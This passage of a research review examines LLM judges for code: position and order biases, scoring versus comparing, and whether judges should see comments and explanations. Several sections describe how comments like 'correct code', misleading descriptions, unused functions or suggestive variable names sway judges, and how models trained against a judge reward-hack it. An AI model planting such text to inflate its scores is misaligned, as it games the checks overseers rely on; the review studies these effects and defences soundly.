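The same experiment had a very high reliability ceiling, but its systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%. A judge can reliably rank systems spread that widely and still be unable to distinguish two that are 7 points apart. Anand estimates that 37 of the 53 published improvements are smaller than a single judge could detect. The estimate is rough because it applies noise measured on 11 systems to other researchers' benchmarks.

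### Software engineering tasks

*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that LLM judges for software work score responses rather than compare them, partly because of order effects. The researchers took 50 examples each of translating code between languages, generating it and summarising it. Models wrote three responses to each example, and the researchers scored all 450 by hand.

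When judges scored responses one at a time, the best method's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores for translation and 0.69 for generation. Comparisons looked much worse. GPT-4o gave the right outcome 57% of the time for translation, 49% for generation and 25% for summaries, while guessing would score 33%. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, its verdicts reportedly agreed on only 13% of translation pairs. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to score responses individually.

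A correlation and an accuracy aren't comparable, though. A judge's scores can follow human scores closely overall and still put two similar responses in the wrong order. A correlation across many tasks also goes up when a judge gives higher scores on tasks where models did well than on tasks where they did badly, which doesn't help it choose between two responses to the same task. A fair test would turn the individual scores into a winner or tie for each pair and measure the accuracy of those verdicts.

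The agreement figures are also hard to reconcile with the accuracies. Three responses to each of 50 tasks make 150 pairs, and the accuracies come in steps of 1/300, which suggests that they cover both orders. When a judge contradicts itself, at most one of its two verdicts can be right. If it agrees with itself on a share *g* of pairs, its accuracy can't exceed

g + (1 − g)/2 = (1 + g)/2

G-Eval, a method that combines repeated judgments from GPT-4o, gave consistent judgments on 17.3% of translation pairs. Its accuracy should therefore be at most 58.7%, but the paper reports 64.7%.

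The agreement figure may count how often the judge gave the same letter after the swap, not how often it chose the same response. If so, low agreement would be a good sign. This would also explain why the judge with the highest agreement, a small Llama 2 model at 79%, was barely more accurate than guessing, since a judge that always answers "A" would also have high agreement and near-chance accuracy. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence about order effects, although the judges clearly did poorly at comparing code summaries.

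### The order of the options in a rubric

A pointwise prompt may list the possible scores with a description of each, so that choosing a score resembles answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of that list matters.

The experiment used ten versions of the score list for a scale from 1 to 5. Five rotated the usual order (1 2 3 4 5, then 2 3 4 5 1, and so on), and five rotated the reverse order. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time, however generous or harsh its scores were.

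All six open-weight judges showed some position bias, but its size and direction differed. On summaries from SummEval, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral.

When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. Moving a typical criterion to another place in the list changed its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and the largest change was 0.8. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests.

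In pointwise scoring, the judge normally scores both answers against the same rubric, with the options in the same order. If it leans towards the last option, it does so for both answers, and some of the error cancels when a program compares the scores. Order bias in a pairwise prompt doesn't cancel this way, because only one answer can have the favoured position.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless report that order has a large effect on which answer wins. They ranked four answers to each prompt by average score over ten different orders, then by the average of ten scores in the standard order. The two rankings had different top answers for 15% to 41% of prompts.

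Order probably didn't cause all of those changes. The judges ran at temperature zero, so ten repetitions in the standard order gave nearly the same whole number each time, and many answers would have tied. Averaging over different orders gives finer scores that can break those ties. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference for any position, changed its top answer for 21% to 38% of prompts. Comparing two fixed orders would have measured the effect of order more directly.

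Using different orders brought the scores closer to human ratings for judges with strong position preferences. Three orders gave about 70% of the benefit of ten, and five gave 87%. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but showing it two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced its position preference by about a third.

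For most of the judges, position preferences were weakest on three- or five-point scales and stronger on two- or nine-point scales. Using a finer scale or a yes/no choice to reduce ties may therefore strengthen these preferences.

### Training a judge to agree with itself

Prompts and repeated calls can reduce these problems, but a developer can also train a judge in both formats. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained a judge whose scores and comparisons should agree. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, and trained it in three stages:

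- In the first stage, it learned from examples that included the task, a rubric, two answers, reasoning and a judgment.
- The second taught it to prefer judgments that ignored irrelevant changes, such as a different order, length or format.
- In the third, it judged the same answers in both formats and received a higher reward when the results agreed.

On the researchers' own benchmark, the trained judge's scores and comparisons agreed 65.5% of the time, a modest improvement over the original model's 60.6%. The other judges tested ranged from 46% to 54%. The test examples came from the same process as the training data, which probably favoured the trained judge.

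Accuracy results are more informative than consistency results because a consistent judge can still be wrong. On PandaLM, a separate set of human-labeled comparisons, the trained judge agreed with people 76.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the original model. Without the third stage it reached 74.5%, so rewarding agreement between the formats seems to have added about 2 points. That stage also added 2 to 3 points on the two other main test sets.

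### Comparisons as training for a pointwise judge

Comparison can also help a judge that will only score answers one at a time. For example, an AI agent may need to check each step before taking the next, with no second response to compare. A small judge can learn to do this from examples marked yes or no for whether they meet a criterion, but those examples often also differ in topic, length and style, and the judge may learn those differences instead.

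Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, addressed this by training the judge on comparisons between similar responses as well as on the original yes/no questions. For each training response that met the criterion, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a similar one that didn't, and vice versa. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if both verdicts matched the intended labels.

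They trained a version of Qwen3-8B for each of six criteria, including factual correctness and whether a response leaks unsafe content, and tested all of them on single responses. They measured macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights the yes and no classes equally.

| Training | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Comparisons only | 75.9 |
| Yes/no questions only | 87.9 |
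| Two separately trained models, merged | 86.6 |
| Yes/no questions and comparisons together | 90.4 |

Training the judge only on comparisons hardly improved its ability to assess a single response, but adding comparisons to yes/no training did help. The gain over yes/no training alone was largest for detecting hallucinations, where the score rose from 94.9 to 99.6, and smallest for safety leaks, where it was within the normal variation between runs.

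The merged model combines two sets of trained weights by averaging them. Earlier work on a judge called Prometheus 2 had found merging better than training on both formats together. Zangooei and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference, which is easiest to see with a single adjustable weight. Suppose the best value of that weight is θ<sub>1</sub> for scoring and θ<sub>2</sub> for comparing, and that errors grow at rates *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> as the weight moves away from each. If a share *w* of the training examples are pointwise, joint training settles near

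θ = [w h<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + (1 − w)h<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub>] / [w h<sub>1</sub> + (1 − w)h<sub>2</sub>]

Suppose the best value of a weight is 0 for scoring (θ<sub>1</sub>) and 1 for comparing (θ<sub>2</sub>). If the weight matters nine times as much for scoring as for comparing, joint training puts it at 0.1, close to the best value for scoring. Merging the two models equally (*w* = 0.5) puts it at 0.5. Joint training can strike a different balance for each weight, while merging moves every weight the same fraction of the way from θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>2</sub>.

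Merging has an advantage when the two models learned from unrelated data, as in Prometheus 2, because averaging cancels some of their separate errors. Here the comparisons came from the same examples as the yes/no questions, so there were fewer separate errors to cancel. This argument relies on a simplified picture of training, and the researchers present their method's advantage as a conjecture that the experiment supports.

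Some of the jointly trained judge's 2.5-point gain could come from extra training data rather than from comparing responses. That judge was trained on newly written responses that weren't in the yes/no judge's training data, and the main results don't include a judge trained on those same responses as ordinary yes/no examples.

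## The case for showing the judge the whole response

Whether a judge scores responses or compares them, the argument for showing it the whole response is that code shows only what a program does, while comments and explanation describe what it is meant to do. A bug is a difference between the two, so a judge that reads only the code has to infer the intended behavior.

Suppose a user asks for the average of a player's last three scores, and a model writes this function:

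```python
def recent_average(scores):
    last = scores[-3:]     # a new player may have fewer
    return sum(last) / 3   # divide by the number of scores
```

A new player with scores of 4 and 6 should get 5, but the function returns 3.33 because it always divides by 3. The last comment describes dividing by the number of scores instead. Without the comments, the judge has no reminder that the list may be shorter, and dividing by 3 looks right in a function about three scores.

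An explanation can also expose a mistake in code that works as described. If the model writes that the code averages "the three highest scores", the judge can see without tracing any code that the model misread the request.

An ideal judge could ignore unhelpful text, so extra text would never lower its accuracy on average. Real judges may not be able to, so the argument needs testing.

### The removal test in CodeJudgeBench

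Jiang and colleagues tested it on the 1,011 code-generation pairs in the first version of CodeJudgeBench. Twelve judges compared the two responses in each pair, reading either the raw responses, only the code with its comments, or only the code without comments. The table shows their accuracy, averaged over the three models that wrote the responses.

| Judge | Raw response | Code with comments | Code without comments |
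|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.55% | 82.03% | 81.39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.03% | 77.96% | 79.29% |
| QwQ-32B | 75.52% | 73.94% | 74.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.78% | 72.91% | 71.47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.57% | 72.91% | 72.36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.98% | 72.38% | 70.67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.01% | 70.26% | 68.84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.71% | 66.96% | 65.79% |
| RM-R1-32B | 67.19% | 64.99% | 62.54% |
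| RM-R1-14B | 66.48% | 65.71% | 62.58% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 65.30% | 64.61% | 63.72% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 60.97% | 59.09% | 58.19% |
| **Average** | **71.43%** | **70.31%** | **69.27%** |

Removing the prose around the code lowered the judges' performance by 1.12 percentage points on average, and removing the comments as well lowered it by another 1.04. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend giving the judge the entire response.

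Eleven of the 12 judges did better with the raw response than with code and comments, and ten did better with code and comments than with bare code. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had its lowest score with the raw response. Claude 4 Sonnet, the next strongest, did about as well with bare code as with the raw response. RM-R1-32B, by contrast, scored 4.65 points higher with the raw response than with bare code.

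Strong judges may need less help working out what a program is for. The prompt for general-purpose judges also included an instruction to solve the problem first, which gives a capable judge its own account of what the code should do. Two judges are too few to establish a trend, though.

### One model's explanations

The gain from prose depends heavily on which model wrote the responses.

| Model that wrote the responses | Pairs | Raw response | Code with comments | Code without comments |
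|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 256 | 65.38% | 62.11% | 60.79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 325 | 79.49% | 79.49% | 79.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 430 | 69.41% | 69.34% | 67.78% |

Claude typically wrote only code, so Jiang and colleagues used the same result for its raw responses and its code with comments. Seeing the prose as well as the code raised judges' accuracy by 3.27 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's, it raised accuracy by only 0.07 points, with six judges doing better and six doing worse. Nearly all the gain comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the responses in a quarter of the pairs. The published average gain of 1.12 points counts the three models equally, and it would fall to 0.86 if every pair counted equally.

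The benefit of comments was spread more evenly, at 1.32 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro's code and 1.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's. For Claude's code it was only 0.25 points, and it would disappear if one judge, RM-R1-14B, were excluded.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs were the hardest to judge, so an explanation could help more. Its explanations may also have been more specific than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Some responses may also have contained several blocks of code, such as a draft and a correction. Extracting the blocks would remove the sentence that identifies which one to use, so the prose would help without giving any evidence about whether the code works. Reading a sample of the responses would show how often this happened.

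Gemini 2.5 Pro did 2.93 points worse at judging its own responses when it could read the prose. A model may find its own explanations convincing because it tends to make the same mistakes when it judges. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also did 1.51 points worse at judging Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses, so this can't be the whole explanation unless the smaller drop was due to chance.

### How much could be chance

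Jiang and colleagues don't give error bars for these results, but a rough estimate is possible. An accuracy of 71% on 1,011 pairs has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of

√(0.71 × 0.29 / 1,011) = 1.4 percentage points

This is larger than the gain from prose or the gain from comments. It overstates the uncertainty, however, because each judge read the same pairs in all three versions, and a pair that is hard in one version is usually hard in the others. For a single judge, the standard error of the difference between two versions is roughly

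√(d / n)

Here *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the share on which the verdict changes between right and wrong. The paper doesn't report *d*. Suppose removing the prose changed the verdict on 15% of the pairs from the two Gemini models and on none of Claude's. Then *d* would be about 10% and the standard error about 1 point, so a difference of less than about 2 points for a single judge could be chance. Only RM-R1-32B gained at least that much from prose, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss of 1.48 points could be chance.

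Averaging over 12 judges reduces the error, but less than it would if their errors were unrelated. If *s* is the standard error for one judge, *k* the number of judges and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, the standard error of the average is

s × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

If *s* is 1 point and there are 12 judges, the standard error is 0.3 points when the judges' errors are unrelated, and a gain of 1.12 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the standard error doubles to 0.6 and the gain is borderline.

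The agreement among judges needs the same caution, because their results aren't independent. If each judge were an independent coin toss, 11 or more of the 12 would favour the raw response only 0.3% of the time. But they all judged the same pairs, so if a few of Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations happened to give away a bug, they could have helped every judge. Seven of the 12 judges also derive from Alibaba's Qwen models. The agreement makes it less likely that the gain is a quirk of one judge, but it doesn't show that a new set of explanations would help.

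Farrag (2026) dealt with the same problem in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a study of the explanations that reviewers write themselves. Six models reviewed the same programs. Farrag grouped results from the same task when calculating uncertainty, and limited the conclusions to those six models. CodeJudgeBench needs similar grouping because one contest problem can supply a pair from each answering model, and this would probably widen the error bars further.

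Two comparisons give stronger evidence. The whole response beat bare code by 2.16 points on average, which is about three standard errors if 15% of all verdicts changed and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.3. Under the same assumptions, the 3.27-point gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro's prose is a little over two standard errors, but it is also the largest of several differences in the table and so the most likely to be partly due to chance.

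### What the test leaves out

Jiang and colleagues ran the removal test only with pairwise prompts. Tripathi and colleagues found that a confident tone affected comparisons more than scores, so an explanation might help a pointwise judge more because the explanation's style would bias it less. A pointwise judge also can't spot a suspicious line by comparing two programs, so a comment could be more useful to it.

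The experiment also covered only code generation. Showing the full response could help more with test writing, the hardest task for most judges, because an explanation that derives the expected output gives the judge steps to check.

The preprint's abstract recommends keeping the "reasoning" in a response, where "reasoning" means the prose that a user sees. The answering models were all reasoning models, but the test didn't include their hidden reasoning traces.

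Contest problems may make explanations look less useful than they are elsewhere. Their statements already specify in detail what a program should do, and judges depend heavily on that information. Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, had judges estimate whether programs from a contest would be accepted. In one version of the experiment, the judges received an identifier for each problem in place of its statement. Supplying the statement raised the ROC-AUC of three judges by between 0.13 and 0.30. (ROC-AUC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen accepted program above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

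Everyday requests are often vaguer. If someone asks for a script to "clean up" a spreadsheet, the explanation may be the only place where the model states how it interpreted the request. A judge that sees the explanation can check whether that interpretation is reasonable and whether the script carries it out.

In other settings, it makes little difference whether the judge sees the whole response or only the code, because there is almost no prose to remove. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), the judge read whole responses, but only 51 of 53,888 samples from the base models had more than 40 characters of text outside the code blocks. A developer who uses such a model can still decide whether to keep the comments in the code the judge sees.

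### Later evidence

No 2026 study seems to have repeated the removal test. In the published paper's abstract, Jiang and colleagues no longer mention the advantage of pairwise comparison or the benefit of raw responses.

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested code judges on the same three kinds of task, but varied the judge's instructions and kept the code fixed. A distracting cue in the prompt lowered one GPT-based judge's accuracy on test writing from 77% to 63%. Irrelevant text can therefore reduce accuracy more than the explanations in CodeJudgeBench improved it, although here the researchers added the cue, not the model under evaluation.

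The closest recent test of whether removal discards evidence concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, gave seven judges records of completed runs and then hid part of each record in one of three ways:

- They replaced several operations with a single higher-level action.
- They hid the work of a second agent and showed only the request to it and the result it returned.
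- They replaced an early part of the history with a marker.

The judges lost 31.0%, 30.9% and 20.3% of their previously correct verdicts, respectively, by giving either a wrong verdict or no usable one. Judges that ruled directly were more likely to be wrong, while those told to identify their evidence first tended to abstain. Restoring the missing records recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts overall.

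These percentages aren't comparable with the 1-point changes in CodeJudgeBench. Sheshanarayana and Goli started only from correct verdicts, so their failure rate can't include wrong verdicts that removal would have corrected. Some failures also come from noise, since restoring the records made wrong 5.2% of the verdicts that had stayed correct after removal. If these overall rates applied to the 31.0% case, about 92 of every 100 originally correct verdicts would be correct after restoration. Missing evidence could then explain about 23 of the 31 failures, but not the other 8.

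The missing material was also a record of what the agent had done. A judge can usually rely on a log of a failed command, but a comment that a function handles every case is only the model's claim. The experiment is strong evidence that judges need facts about what happened, but weaker evidence that they benefit from a model's description of its own work.

*R2E-Gym* (2025) tested models trained to judge patches, or proposed changes to a program, written by a coding agent. A judge trained on each patch together with the agent's thoughts, actions and tool results was 71.8% accurate, while one trained on patches alone was 68.0% accurate. When the judges chose among 26 attempts at each problem, the choice was correct for 42.8% of problems with the full record and 37.6% with patches alone. However, the researchers suspect that the judge with the full record relied partly on how confident the agent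 sounded.

People don't necessarily benefit from explanations either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a function, a description of its purpose and an assertion, which is a line of code that checks the function's result. Some assertions had explanatory comments. The programmers identified 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and the comments didn't improve their accuracy overall.

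The best comments in that experiment described the assertion exactly, even when the assertion was wrong. A programmer could read the mistake in plain English and compare it with the function's description, much as a judge could notice the phrase "three highest scores". The lack of an overall benefit is therefore evidence against that part of the argument, at least for people. The equivalent comment in `recent_average` would be "divide by 3", which repeats the bug. The comment that exposes the bug states a correct intention that the code fails to carry out. Kaufman and colleagues didn't test comments of that kind separately.

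## The case for removing comments and explanation

A computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so they don't affect whether the program is correct. Supporters of removal conclude that a judge of correctness should ignore them too. If a judge accepts `recent_average` with the comment "correct code" and rejects it without the comment, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If the judge sees only the executable code, a comment can't change its verdict.

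The argument is too strong, though, because a comment can also lead a judge to a real bug, as the original comment in `recent_average` might. Removing comments makes verdicts more accurate only if the comments cause more wrong verdicts than they correct, and that depends on who wrote them and why.

### Reward models that read only code

Jiang and colleagues cite AceCodeRM, one of the weaker judges in CodeJudgeBench, as an example of earlier work that processed responses before judging them. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, trained it on about 300,000 pairs of programs. They had a model write 16 programs for each question and ran them against tests. They kept a pair if the better program passed more than 80% of its tests, the worse one passed at least some, and their pass rates differed by more than 40 percentage points.

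The paper doesn't explain why the reward model reads only code, but the training labels suggest a reason. They come from running the programs against tests, and explanations don't affect the results. If the training text had included explanations, the reward model could have learned which phrases tend to accompany failing programs and scored those phrases instead of the code. The usage example on the model's page, TIGER-Lab's *AceCoder*, contains no comments or prose. In it, the model gives scores of −20.5, −1.8, 0.4 and 23.1 to versions of a running-sum function with three, two, one and no errors, respectively.

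Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Themis*, report that most research on reward models for code has relied on execution results, which limits training to whether self-contained code works. Comments are irrelevant to that goal, but if a judge also scores readability, removing them would delete part of what it should assess.

Hiding the prose also doesn't stop a model from exploiting its judge. When Zeng and colleagues trained a base model using AceCodeRM's scores as the reward, it averaged 49.1% on coding benchmarks, compared with 52.3% when the reward came from running tests. They suspect reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its reward without getting better at the task.

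### Six changes that don't affect what a program does

The main evidence for removal comes from *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026. The study used programs that people had submitted to AtCoder's beginner contests in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. It included 200 problems per language, with one correct and one incorrect program for each problem, or 2,000 programs in all. The incorrect programs all ran but gave wrong answers.

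They deleted every comment from these programs and then altered them in six ways, four of which consisted of adding comments:

- **Self-declared correctness:** the comment "correct code" at the top.
- **Authority:** a comment saying that an expert wrote the program.
- **Reverse authority:** a comment saying that a beginner wrote it.
- **Misleading task:** two or three comments, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, that describe the program wrongly but use terms from the problem.
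- **Variable renaming:** 24 random letters in place of each variable name.
- **Illusory complexity:** an extra function that the program never uses.

The main judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each judge saw one program at a time with its problem statement, reasoned briefly and answered "correct" or "incorrect".

Moon and colleagues measured accuracy separately on correct and incorrect programs, which shows the direction of a bias. They call a bias positive if it makes the judge more lenient, which raises accuracy on correct programs and lowers it on incorrect ones, and negative if it does the reverse. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over the six judges and five languages.

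| Change | Made through comments? | Accuracy on correct programs | Accuracy on incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared correctness | Yes | +17.0 | −15.5 |
| Authority | Yes | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Reverse authority | Yes | −6.7 | +4.4 |
| Misleading task | Yes | −21.2 | +9.5 |
| Variable renaming | No | +1.7 | −4.9 |
| Illusory complexity | No | −1.4 | −1.4 |

The two largest effects came from comments. Comments claiming that a program was correct made every judge more lenient in every language, with effects ranging from about 5 points on correct programs for GPT-4o to more than 30 for the smaller Llama model. Comments that misdescribed the program had the opposite effect. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of correct Java programs without comments but only 59.8% with misleading ones. In one example, the judge repeated the false description in its reasons for rejecting a correct program.

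Claims of expertise had almost no effect on average, although Moon and colleagues list them among the positive biases. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually became slightly more lenient, while Llama 3.1 70B became slightly stricter.

Overall accuracy would have hidden the effect of the comment "correct code", because the gain on correct programs and the loss on incorrect ones nearly cancel. For Llama 3.1 70B on Python, the comment raised overall accuracy from 66% to 71%, since the judge had been rejecting half of the correct programs. The comment does harm when only some programs carry it. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 41% of incorrect Java programs with the comment but only 20% of correct ones without it. Anyone using its verdicts to choose between an incorrect program with the comment and a correct one without it would tend to pick the incorrect one.

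To compare groups of results, Moon and colleagues use the mean absolute deviation, the average size of the change in accuracy regardless of direction:

MAD = (1/n) Σ |accuracy after the change − accuracy before it|

It ranged only from 7.4 to 8.0 points across the five languages. For misleading descriptions, it was higher for GPT-4o (20.8) than for GPT-4o mini (16.1), and higher for the 70B Llama model (19.1) than for the 8B one (11.7). Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't necessarily more robust. The Llama comparison is weak support for this, because the 8B model accepted only 12% to 28% of correct programs to begin with, so its acceptance rate had little room to fall.

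### Biases that remain in bare code

Removing comments would undo four of the six changes by restoring the original program. It wouldn't undo the other two, renamed variables and unused functions. These had smaller effects, with a MAD of 4.3 and 3.1 points, but stronger versions had larger effects.

In a follow-up on Python with Gemini 2.0 Flash, random names of two letters or more made the judge more lenient, and longer names had a larger effect. Adding eight unused functions raised the share of incorrect programs the judge accepted from 36.5% to 53.4%. A model trained against a judge that reads only code could learn to write padding like this. A script can delete unused functions, but it can't standardise names without also deleting useful ones.

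Making the judge write tests first didn't remove the bias either. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three test cases from the problem statement, then work through the program with them before giving a verdict. The MAD on Python fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points for correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 for incorrect ones. Misleading descriptions lowered accuracy on correct programs by only 3.3 points, down from 10.8, but claims of correctness still led the judge to accept 6.7 points more of the incorrect programs, down from 11.7.

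The judge's accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. The judge had to work out what the program would do with each input instead of running the tests, so a comment could still influence its answer. Running the tests would avoid this, but it would also reduce the need for a judge.

### Conflicting results from other judges

Jiang and colleagues report in the abstract of the published CodeJudgeBench paper that misleading comments affected all the models, but the abstract doesn't give the size of the effect. They tested reasoning models, which Moon and colleagues did not, so the problem probably isn't limited to judges that reason briefly.

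Faros AI's *The effort halo* found no such effect in the company's own judge, which scores patches from 0 to 1 in evaluations of coding models. One model explores the code and writes a weighted checklist of what a correct patch must do, and another scores each patch against it. The researchers took patches that had failed their tests, changed only the comments, and scored them again.

| Change to failed patches | Average change in score |
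|---|---|
| Neutral comments, or comments repeating the task's wording | −0.009 |
| Persuasive comments claiming that the patch was correct and complete | +0.003 |
| Original comments removed | −0.006 |

None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. They are also small compared with the 0.07 points that the company considers the smallest reliable difference between two models.

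The company had first suspected that comments were raising the scores of failed patches. Models whose failed patches scored higher than expected also wrote more comments, with a correlation of 0.50 across models, but the experiment suggests that the comments weren't the cause. The researchers also added logging, error handling and comments together to 149 failed Python patches, and the average score fell by 0.05, mainly because the larger patches went beyond the scope of the task.

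The judge had a bias that removing comments wouldn't have fixed. Its scores for failed patches written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with one coding tool and 0.47 with another. Faros AI attributes such gaps to the overall structure of the code because it ruled out other explanations.

The company sells evaluations that use this judge, so it has an interest in showing that the judge is hard to fool. It doesn't give error ranges for the comment tests or say how many patches they used. All the patches had failed, so the tests can't show whether a misleading comment would make the judge reject good work, which was the largest effect in Moon and colleagues' study.

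Still, the two studies disagree about whether judges treat a wrong program more favorably when it comes with a claim that it is correct. The checklist may explain this, because a judge that must decide whether a patch meets each of several requirements has less use for a general assurance than one asked for a single verdict. But the studies also used different judges and programs, and neither compared a checklist with a single verdict while keeping these fixed.

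### Natural and inserted comments

Moon and colleagues' results seem to contradict the removal test in CodeJudgeBench, but the two studies used comments from different sources. In CodeJudgeBench, the model that wrote each program also wrote its comments, presumably to explain the code, and judges did about a point better on average with comments than without. Moon and colleagues deleted all the original comments and inserted their own, so their study can't show whether natural comments help.

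Bayes' rule shows why the source matters. After reading a comment, a judge should update the odds that a program is correct as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(comment | correct program) / P(comment | incorrect program)

Suppose models write "handles empty lists" in 30% of their correct programs and 15% of their incorrect ones. The comment is twice as common in correct programs, so a judge that starts at even odds should raise its estimate that the program is correct to two in three. Moon and colleagues put "correct code" on every program, right or wrong, so the comment was equally common in both groups and should have had no effect. A judge that relies on comments because they are usually informative would do well on natural comments and badly on inserted ones.

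Both results can therefore be true, but this explanation for the difference is unproven. The benefit in CodeJudgeBench was small, and Faros AI's tests found no effect from either kind of comment. A direct test would show the same judges the same programs with their original comments, with inserted comments and with no comments.

The two kinds also overlap. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues) points out that real codebases contain outdated and irrelevant comments, which can mislead a judge even though nobody meant them to. The comment "smallest possible value" in the `largest` function was also false, and a model could easily write it by mistake.

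Training can also make natural comments more like inserted ones. If the comment "handles empty lists" earns a higher reward, the model will learn to write it on every program, including those that crash on an empty list. The ratio then falls towards 1, and a judge that still trusts the comment will make the same error as the judges in Moon and colleagues' experiment. This is less of a risk when benchmarking models that never trained against the judge.

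The choice therefore depends on how common misleading comments are. If natural comments raise accuracy by *g* points and misleading ones lower it by *h*, removal improves accuracy once the share of responses with misleading comments exceeds

g / (g + h)

If the gain is 1 point and the loss is 10, the threshold is one response in 11. The real values of *g* and *h* will vary by judge and task, but if natural comments help as little as they did in CodeJudgeBench, even fairly rare deception could justify removing them.

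### Three ways to limit the damage

Removal is simple and doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction to ignore comments. But it also deletes comments that expose bugs, and it leaves names and unused code in place, so a model could move a claim from a comment into a variable name such as `verified_total`. The developer also has to decide what counts as a comment, since Python documentation is often in strings that are technically part of the code.

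Telling the judge to ignore claims of correctness takes almost no effort and keeps the useful comments. Moon and colleagues didn't test this, and results for other biases aren't encouraging. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues told judges to ignore the order of the options in a rubric, the instruction had almost no effect. The wording of instructions can also introduce biases. The cues that Zhao and colleagues added to prompts improved accuracy when they favoured the correct answer and reduced it when they favoured the wrong one.

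The judge can assess both versions of each program in two separate calls, first the bare code and then the commented code. One way to combine the verdicts is to accept a program only if the judge accepts both versions, so that a comment can't overturn a rejection of the bare code. For Llama 3.1 70B on Python, the comment "correct code" raised the share of incorrect programs accepted from 16.5% to 41.9%, and this rule would bring it back to 16.5% or less.

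The rule still lets a comment count against a program, so a judge can use one that reveals a bug. But a false description can also make a judge reject a correct program, as happened with GPT-4o. This matters less in training, because a model has no incentive to write comments that lower its reward. An outdated comment written in good faith could still have this effect, and the rule would make an overly strict judge even stricter. The equivalent for pairwise comparison is to name a winner only when both versions produce the same winner, and otherwise to call a tie.

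*ALIBI*, a 2026 study of attacks on models that look for security flaws, proposes similar defences but rejects removing all comments because earlier work found that comments help such models. No study seems to have compared removal, instructions and a two-version check on the same programs with both natural and inserted comments. For now, the case for the two-version rule rests mostly on logic, since under that rule a claim of correctness can't raise a program's chance of acceptance above what it would be for the code alone.

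## Whether a judge can check the reasoning it reads

A comment such as "correct code" gives a judge nothing to check. A reasoning trace contains the steps that led to an answer, and a judge that can tell which steps are false can use them as evidence. If the judge can't, the trace can only persuade it, because models write fluent reasoning for wrong answers as well as right ones. People who want the judge to see the full response assume it can check the reasoning, while those who want to remove text expect it to accept the reasoning without checking.

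Some steps are also easier to check than others. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an olympiad problem, in which a model claims that every root of r<sup>k</sup> + r<sup>k−1</sup> + … + r − k = 0, apart from r = 1, has an absolute value below 1. A judge can refute this with one line of algebra, because for k = 2 the left side is r² + r − 2 = (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is also a root.

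A judge can't catch a false fact by checking algebra. One question in the study by Tu and colleagues asks who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns". In its trace, the answering model puts the song on the wrong album, then gives a coherent explanation that ends with the wrong name. A judge that doesn't already know the album or the name will find nothing wrong.

### The same answers with and without a trace

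Tu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA contain factual questions, and those in HotpotQA require combining several facts. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH500 contains competition math problems. Four models answered the questions, and up to ten models judged the answers one at a time, with and without the reasoning trace.

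The next table covers Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions. Only 23.2% of those answers were right. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the truth. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates.

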